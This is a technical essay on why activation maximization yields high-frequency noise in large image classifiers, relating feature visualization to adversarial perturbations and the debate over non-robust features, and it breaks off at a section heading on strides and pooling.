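# High-frequency patterns and non-robust features in activation maximization of large image models

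## Activation maximization, image frequencies and adversarial perturbations

Activation maximization is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a network, such as a neuron or the output for one class, and uses a program to search for the image that makes that part respond most strongly. The researcher then interprets this image as a picture of what the part detects. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the method for artificial networks in 2009.

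Instead of optimizing an image, researchers could look for the photographs that most excite a given part of the model. But a photograph contains many things, so if a neuron fires for a bird on a branch, researchers can't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimization can separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them, because an optimized image contains what the search added to raise the response.

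In practice, the image produced by activation maximization is often useless. On large modern networks, it tends to look like coloured noise or a dense, unrecognisable texture. One explanation is that the optimization fills the image with fine-grained patterns that the network responds to but people cannot see.

### The objective and a single step

Let $x$ be an image, stored as an array of pixel values, and let $a(x)$ be the response of the chosen unit when the network processes $x$. The unit can be a neuron, a channel, a direction in the space of activations or the score for a class. Activation maximization looks for

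$$x^\star = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

No program can try every image, so the search follows the gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$. This is an array the same size as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the response would rise if that one pixel value rose slightly. Starting from random noise $x_0$, each step moves the whole image a little in that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t),$$

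where $\eta$ is the step size. Training a network uses the same machinery to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search stops after a set number of steps or once the response passes a threshold. It finds a local maximum, with no guarantee that a better image does not exist elsewhere.

For a class, $a(x)$ is usually the logit $f_k(x)$, the raw score that a classifier gives class $k$ before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better images from logits than from probabilities. A common explanation is that a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. A channel inside the network responds at many positions in the image, so its objective is the sum of those responses, $a(x) = \sum_{i,j} A_c(i,j)$, where $A_c(i,j)$ is the response of channel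 $c$ at position $(i,j)$.

This bare search fails even on old, small networks. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet. The network classifies the optimized image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise. Old and new networks therefore differ mainly in whether the usual remedies fix the search, and those remedies depend on describing an image by its frequencies.

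### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$,

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um/W + vn/H)} = r(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of times a wave repeats across the image's width and height, respectively. The magnitude $r$ is the strength of that wave, and the phase $\varphi$ sets where its crests lie. The inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, adds the waves together and returns the original image exactly. A colour image has one transform for each colour channel.

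A photo of an evening sky that fades from pale at the horizon to dark overhead is nearly all low frequency, because its brightness changes gradually across the whole picture. The weave in a close-up photo of cloth is high frequency. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels has the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. A sharp edge combines waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at the edge.

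People recognize images mostly by that alignment. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (1979), Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues kept the phases of a photograph and set every magnitude to one. The picture remained recognizable, with emphasized edges and some added noise. When they kept the magnitudes and discarded the phases, they got a small bright region on a dark background that did not resemble the original. They also combined the phases of a blurred photograph with the average magnitude of many images, which they thought was probably the better way to restore it. Magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), a method from 2023, applies the same combination to activation maximization. A later review, *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), adds that under various conditions, such as when a signal has finite length, the phase alone determines the signal up to an overall scale.

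Photographs do not spread their energy evenly over the frequencies. The power of a wave, $r^2$, falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is its frequency, so the magnitude falls roughly as $1/f$. A wave that repeats 100 times across a typical photograph has about a ten-thousandth of the power of one that repeats once. In 1993 Ruderman and Bialek connected such measurements to scale invariance: the statistics of natural scenes seem to stay the same when the scale of viewing changes. The $1/f^2$ law fits this neatly. The energy between $f$ and $2f$ is

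$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{C}{s^2}\,2\pi s\,ds = 2\pi C\ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $f$. Every doubling of frequency holds the same energy, so shrinking a scene to half its size moves the waves up by one doubling and leaves the overall distribution as it was. This natural-image spectrum gives a yardstick for optimized images: an image with far more energy at high frequencies than the law allows does not have the statistics of a photograph, whatever it depicts.

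### The Fourier parametrization and augmentations

Olah and colleagues built the natural spectrum into the search. Their program does not adjust pixels. It adjusts an array $z$ of Fourier coefficients and computes the image from them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write this Fourier parametrization as

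$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $w$ is a fixed set of weights, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Weights that follow the natural spectrum are proportional to $1/f$.

Suppose the gradient with respect to the amplitude of one wave in the image is $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the matching entry of $z$ is $wg$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes that entry by $\eta wg$ and the wave's amplitude by $\eta w^2 g$. With $w = 1/f$ and equal gradients, the wave that repeats 100 times changes a ten-thousandth as much as the wave that repeats once. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so in their case the change scales more like $w$ than $w^2$, and the wave that repeats 100 times changes about a hundredth as much.

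The weights $w$ are what make optimizing Fourier coefficients different from optimizing pixels. If $w$ equals one everywhere, plain gradient ascent on the coefficients changes the image in the same way as gradient ascent on pixels, up to a constant factor. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) compared pixels, unweighted coefficients and weighted coefficients, and reported notable differences in image quality.

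Although this parametrization handicaps high frequencies, it can still produce every image that pixels can form, and high frequencies will build up if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the parametrization only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different maxima, though it did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns when they switched off every other remedy.

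Their second remedy was augmentation. Before each step the program changes the image at random, and the search must find an image that works on average over the changes $\tau$:

$$z^\star = \arg\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w))\big)\big].$$

In the 2017 recipe, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. It repeats this for 2,560 steps. Small shifts disrupt fine patterns but barely alter broad patches of colour. Moving a single-pixel checkerboard by one pixel, for example, swaps all its black and white squares, so a pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position adds little to the unit's average activation.

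### The same gradient in an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to change a model's output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make "small" precise by fixing a set of allowed changes. Their usual set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which lets every pixel value move by at most a budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the loss $L$, the number that measures how wrong the model is about the true label $y$. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss:

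$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by $\alpha$, according to the sign of its gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the original photograph.

The loss gradient consists of the gradients that activation maximization follows. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j - \nabla_x f_y,$$

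where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives class $j$. The attack lowers the logit of the true class and raises its competitors, the likeliest ones most. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ can drop the loss and climb $f_t$ directly, and then the gradient is exactly the one for visualizing class $t$.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran both procedures. For visualization, they started from random coefficients and took 1,000 steps. For an attack, they started from a photograph, took 30 steps, penalized rough perturbations and projected the perturbation back into the budget after every step. The budget was 0.01 for one network and 0.05 for another, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack made the networks classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly while the picture still looked like a ladybug.

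| | Activation maximization | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random noise | A photograph |
| Budget | None; the image can move any distance | At most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value |
| Target | Any unit, including inner channels | The model's output |
| Hoped-for result | An image that people can recognize | A change that people do not notice |

Adversarial attacks and activation maximization apply the same formula to different images. An attack measures the gradient close to a photograph, while activation maximization takes most of its steps far from any photograph. The shared formula makes a pattern that matters in attacks a plausible cause of bad optimized images, but researchers still have to show that those images contain it.

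### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel. Later layers apply further filters to those maps, so the network can combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. VGG and GoogLeNet, both from 2014, are convolutional networks, as are ResNets, which add shortcuts around groups of layers to allow much deeper networks.

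A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a set of patches. The common model ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, and the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value is added to the first. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first block on. A feed-forward layer then processes each vector separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and reducing it back to 768. An additional vector, the CLS token, passes through the blocks with the patches, and the classifier uses it to score the classes. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues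 (2022) adapt the channel objective to ViTs by choosing one entry of the vector and summing its values over all patches.

### Where the recipe stops working

The 2017 recipe produced images that people could interpret on GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's announcement of the work, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. In 2023 Fel and colleagues reported that the recipe also works on VGG, given enough augmentations, but fails on ResNet50V2 and a ViT no matter how many they used. The ViT images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. Fel and colleagues were introducing a competing method, MACO, so they had an interest in showing the recipe's limits.

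Other results make this somewhat less clear. Ghiasi and colleagues, who used augmentations and a smoothness penalty, found that high-frequency patterns dominated the images for a ViT's queries, keys and values, but they obtained readable images from its feed-forward layers. They suspected that the narrower layers pack too many concepts into 768 numbers, which would explain the patterns without non-robust features. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi reported recognizable class motifs for ResNet50V2 and "more abstract and diffuse" images for ViT-B/16 that still showed the red and black spots of a ladybug. Their published algorithm has no weights $w$, so it does not exactly replicate the 2017 method.

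Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models give more abstract images, but size alone cannot explain the pattern. They count 25.6 million parameters in ResNet50V2 and 86 million in ViT-B/16, while the 16-layer VGG is larger than both, with about 138 million. Depth and architecture are likelier explanations.

High-frequency artifacts remain a problem in recent work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the 2017 method because search without constraints often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies gradient ascent to image generators, treats drift towards high-frequency noise as the main failure its constraints must prevent. However, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the model.

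One hypothesis is that large models respond to non-robust features, many of them at high frequencies that people barely notice. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with that label. The objective does not penalize such patterns, so gradient ascent adds them wherever they raise the unit's response fastest, and they obscure anything else the optimized image might show.

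## Non-robust features and why gradient ascent would find them

The idea of a non-robust feature comes from research on adversarial attacks. Earlier work tended to treat adversarial examples (photographs with an adversarial perturbation added) as a sign of a flaw in the model, such as overfitting to the training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that they arise instead from faint patterns in photographs that really do predict the label. On this account, a classifier learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can rewrite them without anyone noticing. If this is right, activation maximization can reach the same patterns.

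### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its mean over the dataset is zero and its variance is one. A measure of how furry an image looks would count, and so would a weighted sum of pixel values. To keep the formulas simple, they assume two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels.

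A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation stays at or above $\gamma$ after an attacker has changed every image in the way that hurts the feature most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

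Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use on $x$, such as those within a budget $\varepsilon$. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Under the worst allowed perturbation, it points, on average, to the wrong class. For more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature of class $c$ non-robust if a perturbation makes it correlate with some other class instead.

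A feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 measurements, each equal to $0.02y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label $y$ is either 1 or −1. The sign of one measurement matches the label only 50.8 percent of the time, but the sign of their sum matches it 97.7 percent of the time, because the noise largely cancels and the small signals add up. If an attacker subtracts $0.04y$ from every measurement, each change is a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one measurement, but the sign of the sum is now wrong 97.7 percent of the time.

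Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the general formula for linear features, $f(x)=a^\top x/\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

The number $\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the dataset, and $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the most a perturbation of size one can change $a^\top x$. For the sum of 10,000 measurements, the correlation is about 0.89 and the attack subtracts twice that. On photographs of trucks and frogs, Goh found that single high-frequency directions were less useful and less robust than low-frequency ones. No single direction was both useful and fragile, but Goh got such a feature by adding up many of the fragile directions, as in the invented example.

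Ordinary training does not penalize the use of these sums. In the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier predicts $\mathrm{sgn}\big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\big)$. Its loss depends only on how useful the features are, and falls as the weighted features correlate better with the label. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the loss after the worst allowed perturbation, so relying on fragile features can increase the loss.

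### Training on relabelled and rebuilt images

The definitions don't establish whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether they do on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the animal photographs in the much larger ImageNet collection into nine classes.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. For each training photograph, they picked a target class $t$ and ran projected gradient descent until a standard ResNet-50 assigned the photograph to $t$. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), or less than 1 percent of the brightness range for a typical pixel value. They then replaced the label with $t$, trained a new network on these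 images alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With targets chosen at random, most of the training pictures labelled "frog" showed something else, yet the new network learned to recognize frogs. It reached 63.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, and 87.9 percent on Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained on the original photographs reached 95.3 and 96.6 percent.

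A harder version shifts every class to the next one, so that all dogs become "frogs". The visible content now predicts the training label perfectly, so a network that relies on it will fail on correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy on those photographs was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on Restricted ImageNet. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, it got only 16.2 percent. The network had learned more from features that people could not see than from the visible content. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust model, the new network got 5.8 percent on the correct labels and 65.5 percent on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content.

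For the other dataset they rebuilt each image so that it kept only the features a chosen network uses. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in the network's penultimate layer. Starting from an unrelated photograph, gradient descent on the pixels looks for

$$x_r=\arg\min_{z}\ \lVert g(z)-g(x)\rVert_2,$$

and the result gets the label of $x$. Because the starting photograph has nothing to do with that label, whatever remains of it should not help a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues did this once with a robust model and once with a standard one, then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. They tested these networks on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack.

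| Training images | Training method | No attack | $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with a robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with a standard model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some resistance to adversarial attacks, though much less than adversarial training gives. The dataset therefore accounts for part of the network's vulnerability.

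This rebuilding procedure closely resembles activation maximization, but it tries to match a whole vector of activations instead of maximizing one unit. With a standard model, the rebuilt images still tended to look like the photographs they started from, so the search had reproduced a different image's activations with little visible change.

Ilyas and colleagues also started the search from random noise, as activation maximization usually does. Images rebuilt this way with a robust model resembled the originals, while those rebuilt with a standard model did not. Yet a network trained on the standard model's unrecognizable images classified 45.6 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. This result is the closest the 2019 experiments come to testing the non-robust feature hypothesis for activation maximization, because it shows that an image produced from noise by gradient steps can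 look meaningless and still contain information about its class.

### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. One comment was that the network trained on the randomly relabelled images could have learned from robust features too faint to see, such as a trace of green in a perturbation towards "frog". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled set, it reached 23.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The original paper's accuracy there was 63.3 percent, but Goh compares the 23.5 percent with 88 percent, which is close to the paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet. Leakage could therefore explain more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests, and a nonlinear classifier might extract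 more. On the set with shifted labels, the same test gave 6.81 percent, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the shifted labels for this reason. The 43.7 percent accuracy from the shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 percent from the random ones.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised the possibility that the result comes from distillation, in which a new network copies an old one by learning from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the result also holds when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot come from copying weights. They argued that the old network must be passing on features, which was their own hypothesis.

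Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without any such features. The method needs the network under attack, $f$, and ten more networks $f_i$ trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each step moves the image along

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\big]\Big),$$

which pushes $f$ towards the target class while keeping the other networks on the true one. Within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 this fooled $f$ on 98.6 percent of images but fooled a freshly trained network on only 0.8 percent. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the fresh network on 52.1 percent. When Nakkiran relabelled the special images with shifted labels and trained on them, the new network scored 2.5 percent on correctly labelled photographs.

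Nakkiran also gave a toy case in which the vulnerability to small changes comes entirely from training. Each image is almost uniformly black or white, with pixel values near $-1$ or $+1$, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule still classifies the images correctly when each pixel changes by up to 0.9, but a ResNet18 that has memorized the wrong labels changes its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

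Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings and said they had never claimed that features explain every adversarial example. They also argued that the special images supported their view, because models learned nothing from them. In their original experiments on five architectures, the perturbations most often fooled those that learned best from the relabelled images, and Nakkiran's images fell on the same trend line. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates samples that directly use non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

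One result in Nakkiran's comment is stronger evidence against the original paper than the exchange suggests. When he replicated the experiment with ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the new network scored 23.7 percent on the correct labels and 40.4 percent on the shifted ones, so it relied more on visible content. With $\ell_2$ attacks the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 percent. He used different budgets from the original paper, and ten attack steps instead of a hundred. The network learned something from hidden features in both cases, but whether it relies on them more than on visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack.

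Nakkiran needed ten extra networks in the objective to get rid of the non-robust features, and he concluded that the standard attack does find them. Activation maximization follows the plain gradient of a single network, so nothing in it filters out these features or the bugs.

The definition also drew criticism. Nakkiran called it vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural images. Goh built such a feature by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the gap in the definition but pointed out that such mixtures could not have produced their result with shifted labels. An attack would flip only the useless part, so the network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

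In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful outside classification. They took images rebuilt with robust and standard models and trained networks on them in four ways. One was supervised classification, and the other three use no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original photographs. In the worst of the four tasks, the CIFAR-10 images with robust features scored 0.791 and those with non-robust features scored 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained on different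 tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

Their test may exaggerate the difference. An image rebuilt with a standard model still looks like the unrelated photograph it started from, and nothing in training without labels favors the faint pattern over the obvious picture. The network would then learn the picture, which does not predict the label. Even if the result is correct, it does not show that classifiers lack non-robust features. Activation maximization shows what one network responds to, and a shortcut can raise a class logit as much as any other feature. The result is more relevant to whether an image optimized on one network will also activate another.

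Li and colleagues also used a stronger method, AutoAttack, to attack the networks trained on supposedly robust images. Accuracy was 18.9 percent for ordinary classification at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85 percent in the original paper, but only 0.23 percent for contrastive learning under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Removing non-robust features from the images therefore does not make every network trained on them robust.

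These studies all use perturbed or rebuilt images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) instead looks for harm from non-robust features on unmodified photographs, and identifies test images on which robust models outperform standard ones. Finding such images proves little by itself, because any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some images. The paper also reports causal evidence for a mechanism behind the errors, which would be the more important result if others confirm it.

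### A linear unit with many weak inputs

Non-robust features could influence a classifier without dominating its optimized images. A small calculation shows why gradient ascent might let them dominate. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a unit's response is

$$a(x)=x_0+0.05\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}x_i.$$

The strong coordinate $x_0$ has weight 1 and stands for something a person would recognize, such as the broad outline of a head. Each of the 10,000 weak coordinates has weight 0.05 and stands for a fine pattern. The coordinates are perpendicular directions in the space of images, like the waves of a Fourier transform.

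A linear response grows without limit as the image gets stronger, so the example fixes the norm of the image at $\sqrt2$. The best image is then proportional to the vector of weights $w$, whose norm is

$$\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{1^2+10{,}000\times0.05^2}=\sqrt{26},$$

and the highest possible activation is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{26}=\sqrt{52}\approx7.2$.

In this image the strong coordinate is about 0.277 and each weak one about 0.014. The strong coordinate contributes 0.277 to the activation and the weak ones together contribute about 6.93, which is $25/26$ of the total, or 96 percent. The weak coordinates also hold the same share of the image's energy, so the fine patterns have 25 times as much energy as the outline of the head. The activation would fall only from 7.21 to 7.07 if the search put all the energy into the weak coordinates, but it would fall to 1.41 if the search used only the outline.

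Stopping early does not help, because the gradient of this unit is $w$ at every point. Each step therefore adds the same mixture, 96 percent of which is weak in both energy and effect. An attacker who follows the same gradient adds this mixture to a photograph, which provides a visible picture underneath, while an image optimized from noise has no picture underneath.

So far, the weak coordinates could be any faint patterns. One reason to expect high-frequency patterns in particular is that there are so many high frequencies. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 waves for each colour channel, and only 317 of them repeat ten times or fewer across the image. If a network spreads small weights over all 50,176 waves, most of the total weight lies at higher frequencies.

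Another reason is that the spectral magnitudes of photographs fall roughly as $1/f$. If a wave that repeats 100 times and one that repeats once are to contribute equally to a unit's response on photographs, the unit's weight on the finer wave must be 100 times larger. With the norm of the whole image fixed, the best optimized image then gives the finer wave 100 times the amplitude, the reverse of the order in photographs. The search limits the total energy but does not account for how rare strong fine waves are in nature. The weights $w$ of the Fourier parametrization are meant to correct for this.

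### Where a deep network may differ

A deep network is close to linear only for small changes to the image. As activation maximization moves the image away from its starting point, some internal units switch on and others off, which changes the gradient. A fine pattern that raised the response at first may stop doing so after a hundred steps. Ilyas and colleagues doubt that linearity fully explains adversarial examples, because some attacks succeed where the classifier is far from locally linear, and less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

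The network may also demand several things at once. Suppose the unit multiplies its two kinds of evidence, so that

$$a(x)=x_0\cdot0.05\sum_i x_i.$$

At the same norm, the best image now splits its energy equally between the strong coordinate and the weak ones and reaches an activation of 5. A unit that requires a head-shaped outline before it responds to fur would keep the outline in its optimized image. Whether weak patterns dominate depends on how far they can replace visible ones in activating the unit, and a calculation with a linear unit can't determine this.

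Augmentation can also reduce the weak coordinates' share. If small shifts cut the effective weight of each weak coordinate from 0.05 to 0.01, their share falls from 96 to 50 percent. This might be why augmentation was enough for GoogLeNet and VGG. If so, it would fail on networks whose fine patterns keep their effect under small shifts, or whose weights on those patterns are larger initially.

The 2019 definitions concern features that predict a label, so they fit well when the search targets a class logit. A channel in the middle of a network has no label, and it can be sensitive to small perturbations without responding to anything that predicts a class. The experiments on relabelled images do not show how often this happens.

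Finally, the experiments show that useful patterns exist near photographs, but far from photographs a unit may respond to patterns that never helped it during training and predict nothing. Such patterns would be bugs in Nakkiran's sense. An image containing them could look just as noisy as one with non-robust features, so we can't tell from an image's appearance whether it contains non-robust features.

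### Four predictions

If non-robust, high-frequency features are what make optimized images unreadable, four things should follow.

1. Optimized images for standard models should have more high-frequency energy than the natural-image spectrum allows. This follows from the linear example once the weak coordinates lie mostly at high frequencies. It is a weak test, because other explanations predict the same excess. If a network's architecture alone favours fine patterns, for instance, an untrained network of the same design should show them too, and no feature of the data can be responsible for that.

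2. Optimized images for robust models should have less high-frequency energy. Adversarial training penalizes features that a small perturbation can reverse, so it should shrink the weights on them. In the linear example, reducing each weak weight from 0.05 to 0.005 brings the weak coordinates' share down from 96 to 20 percent, even though their number stays the same. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise argues that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, and it links this to reduced superposition, a network's representation of more features than it has dimensions. The comparison should use the same architecture and the same search settings for both models. A readable image from a robust model would not be enough on its own, since adversarial training may also change the network in other ways.

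3. Limiting high frequencies during the search should make the image legible on an unchanged standard model, and the activation should fall. The linear unit still has its strong coordinate, so a search that cannot use the weak ones will find it, at an activation of 1.41 instead of 7.21. The size of a real drop would depend on how strict the limit is and on how the unit combines its evidence. If legibility returned without any loss of activation, the noise would have been a failure of the optimizer, which missed an equally good and clearer image. If the image stayed unreadable with its high frequencies under control, something else must be hiding the content. Ilyas and colleagues foresaw a difficulty with success as well. They argued that methods which impose human expectations on explanations, and they cited the 2017 work on feature visualization among these, hide features that are predictive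 for the model. A legible image obtained in this way may therefore leave out much of what drives the unit.

4. An unreadable image made on one standard model should still excite other models trained on similar data. Non-robust features belong to the data, so separately trained networks should learn some of the same ones, while accidents of one network's weights should not carry over. For a class logit the test is simple: show the image to a second network and read off the same class. A fair comparison would include an image with the same magnitudes and scrambled phases, in case any strong fine texture excites the second network. For most inner units the test is harder, since a second network has no exact counterpart.

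Existing attacks suggest that any such transfer will be partial. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) perturbed photographs until a standard ResNet50 assigned them to a chosen class, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. When they used their best objective for this source model, DenseNet121, another convolutional network, assigned the same images to the chosen class 77.9 percent of the time. The rate was 15.3 percent for ResNet50V2, 3.9 percent for a ViT, and 0.4 percent for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Springer and colleagues inferred that standard networks may have few features in common, even when their architectures are similar. Activation maximization has no such limit on pixel changes, so its images could transfer better than these attacks did. But a failure to transfer from a convolutional network to a ViT would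 be only weak evidence against non-robust features as the explanation, because the two networks may have learned different ones. A failure between two copies of the same architecture, trained on the same photographs from different random weights, would be much harder to reconcile with that explanation.

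## Where the high frequencies in optimized images come from

In 2023 Fel and colleagues compared a vision transformer's optimized images with photographs and found that the optimized images had clearly more high-frequency energy, as the hypothesis about non-robust features predicts. But the way a network downsamples images can also produce high-frequency patterns, regardless of what the network has learned.

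### The spectrum of a vision transformer's images

Fel and colleagues used the Fourier parametrization to optimize ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet logits of a ViT, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the results:

$$\bar r(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathcal{F}(x_i^\star)(u,v)\big|,\qquad N=10{,}000.$$

Fel and colleagues computed the same average over the ImageNet training photographs. The optimized images had a much larger share of their energy at high frequencies than the photographs did. They say they did not see this in older models such as VGG or LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, but their main text shows no spectra for those models.

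The average covers every class, so a few odd classes probably did not cause the excess high-frequency energy. The size of the excess is harder to state because the paper shows the two spectra only as pictures, without a slope or ratio. The magnitudes also leave out phase, so they cannot show whether the extra energy comes from noise, a regular grid or the sharp edges of many small objects. The comparison covers only the class logits of one ViT, not its inner units or ResNet50V2, where the 2017 recipe also failed.

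Fel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the excess may come from the low-frequency weights $w$, which might no longer work in very deep models. These weights are the same for every network, so if they stop working in very deep models, the gradient must be different there.

The 2017 recipe uses the Adam optimizer, which moves each entry of $z$ by about $\eta$ per step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. After $T$ such steps, every entry has moved by about $\eta T$, and the corresponding wave in the image has an amplitude of about $w\eta T=\eta T/f$, which matches the $1/f$ spectrum of natural images. In this approximation, high frequencies exceed that spectrum only if their gradients are more consistent from step to step than those of the low frequencies, whose entries then move back and forth and make little progress.

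Greater depth might have this effect, but so might attention, the patch embedding or how the model was trained. To isolate depth, researchers would need to train one architecture at several depths and compare the spectra.

### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

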